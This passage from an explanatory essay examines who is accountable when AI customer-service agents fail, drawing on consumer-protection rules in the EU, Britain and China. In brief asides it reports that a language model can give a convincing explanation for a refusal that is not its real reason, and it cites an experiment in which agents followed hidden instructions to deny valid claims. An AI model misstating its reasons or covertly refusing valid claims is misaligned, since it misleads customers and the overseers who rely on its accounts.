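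One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to take over. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that the focus on these drew attention away from the automation, which had left the pilots out of practice and then disconnected at a critical moment.

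A human agent who takes over a failed AI conversation is in a similar position, though with much less at stake. The customer is already angry, and the agent may have to explain that the AI's promise doesn't count. Chinese customers have complained about this. A Legal Daily article that appeared on the Xinhua news site in September 2026 quotes one who never received a coupon that a platform's AI had promised. The platform's human staff replied that the AI's answer was not valid. These staff probably had no part in configuring the AI, but they had to defend the decision.

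Performance figures can make this worse. Suppose customers rate human agents 4.3 out of five on average when they reach them directly, and 2.5 when they come from a failed AI conversation, whichever agent serves them. A human agent with 10% of cases from failed AI conversations averages 4.12. An equally good colleague with 40% averages 3.58 and may lose a bonus. The firm could avoid this by comparing ratings only among cases that arrived the same way. It could also count the poor ratings in the AI agent's record, so that the managers who run it see the effect of its failures.

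Elish's idea applies to blame inside the firm, though not to legal liability, since the firm pays the compensation and nobody sues the human agent. Internal blame still matters because it affects pay and jobs, and a firm that blames the last person in the conversation has no reason to look at its instructions. Human agents can also be at fault. In the Taobao trial, supervisors put less effort into chats with frustrated customers, and someone who approves refunds without reading the cases deserves some of the blame. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an AI agent's decision if they had the information to judge it, enough time, and the power to change it.

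The people who choose the agent's instructions, refund limits and escalation triggers meet that test more often than the person who takes over the chat. A firm can name one manager to answer for those choices. Similarly, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) already requires financial firms to assign responsibilities to named senior managers, and it can fine a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. The FCA has said it will rely on existing rules like these for AI instead of writing separate ones.

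### What a customer needs to contest a decision

To contest a decision, a customer needs a record of what happened, a reason for the decision, and a reviewer with the power to change it. Moffatt had a screenshot as a record. A customer who closes the chat window may have no record, and one who talked to a voice system is even less likely to have one. The Legal Daily article advises customers to keep screenshots and recordings, which puts the work on the person with the least experience of disputes. A firm could instead email every customer a transcript. In the EU, people can also request a copy of the personal data a firm holds about them, which generally includes their conversations, but the firm normally has a month to reply.

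The reason for a refusal has to be specific enough to check. If a shop tells a customer that it refused a return because the parcel arrived on day 33 and the limit is 30 days, the customer can dispute the date or explain that they were in hospital. "Your request does not meet our policy" gives the customer nothing to dispute. A language model can later write a convincing explanation that has little to do with why it refused, so the firm should take the reason from the rule and data used in the decision rather than ask the model for one.

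Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes entirely on its own if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When a firm relies on the contract or on consent, the customer still has the right to have a person intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision. Regulators' guidance lists cancelling a contract as a legal effect, so an AI agent that closes an account is more likely to fall under the article than one that refuses a small refund.

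Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened these rights. In 2023 the court ruled that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision under Article 22 if lenders relied on it heavily. A firm therefore can't necessarily avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes. In 2025 the court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the software used their data to reach the result, and that a complex formula isn't enough. Britain relaxed its version of the article in 2025, so firms can automate significant decisions in more cases, but they must still tell people about those decisions and let them ask for human intervention.

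Financial regulators also set deadlines for handling complaints. An American credit card company that receives a written billing dispute must usually acknowledge it within 30 days and settle it within 90. A British financial firm must investigate complaints competently and impartially, and generally has eight weeks to give a final response. After that, the customer can go to an ombudsman, who can order compensation. These duties apply whether a person or an AI agent reads the complaint first. But if an AI agent labels a complaint as a question and closes the chat, the firm may never start counting the eight weeks. A reviewer should therefore check closed conversations for complaints the AI agent missed.

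China's national standard on AI and human service, in force since September 2026, calls for firms to pass on the customer's identity, history and description of the problem when a case moves from AI to a person, and not to ask for them again. The standard is voluntary, so a firm can't be fined just for ignoring it. One of its drafters told Legal Daily that regulators and courts could still use it as a reference when they judge a firm's service.

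### Whether recorded conversations make firms more accountable

Some supporters of automation argue that AI agents make firms easier to hold to account, because software records every word while a telephone call may leave only a short note. The strongest evidence would be refunds to customers who never complained. Suppose an outdated instruction makes an AI agent refuse one valid $80 refund in every 1,000 conversations, at a firm with 45,000 conversations a week. After ten weeks, the agent has wrongly refused 450 customers. If 4% of them complain, the firm refunds 18 people a total of $1,440. With full records, the firm can find every conversation in which the agent used the instruction and refund all 450 customers, which costs $36,000.

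The same figures show why a firm might prefer not to look for the other 432 customers, even if it has a record that would let it find them. FCA rules partly address this. When complaints reveal a recurring problem, a financial firm should consider whether to compensate affected customers who haven't complained, but most shops have no similar duty.

The comparison with unrecorded calls also overstates AI's advantage, because many contact centres record their calls, and a written chat with a human agent leaves the same transcript as one with an AI agent. AI adds a record of the data the agent read and the tools it called. An engineer can also run the same conversation 100 times, count how often the AI agent refuses, then change the instruction and try again, which nobody can do with a human agent. This test works only if the firm has kept the old instructions and can still use the same version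 of the model, which the vendor may have replaced.

A transcript alone may not show why an AI agent acted as it did. In the experiment where AI agents had private instructions to deny valid claims, customers would have seen what looked like an ordinary refusal. Only someone who could read the instructions would have known that the firm had ordered it. Customers can't see those instructions, and a firm has little reason to disclose them.

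Accountability therefore depends on who can get the records and how long firms keep them. Privacy law discourages firms from keeping personal data longer than they need it, but a firm that deletes conversations after 90 days may destroy the evidence before a customer files a claim. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the airline was best placed to show what the bereavement fare would have been but didn't, so the Civil Resolution Tribunal assumed that the evidence wouldn't have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. If courts treat missing AI records the same way, firms will have a good reason to keep them, at least for customers who go to court.
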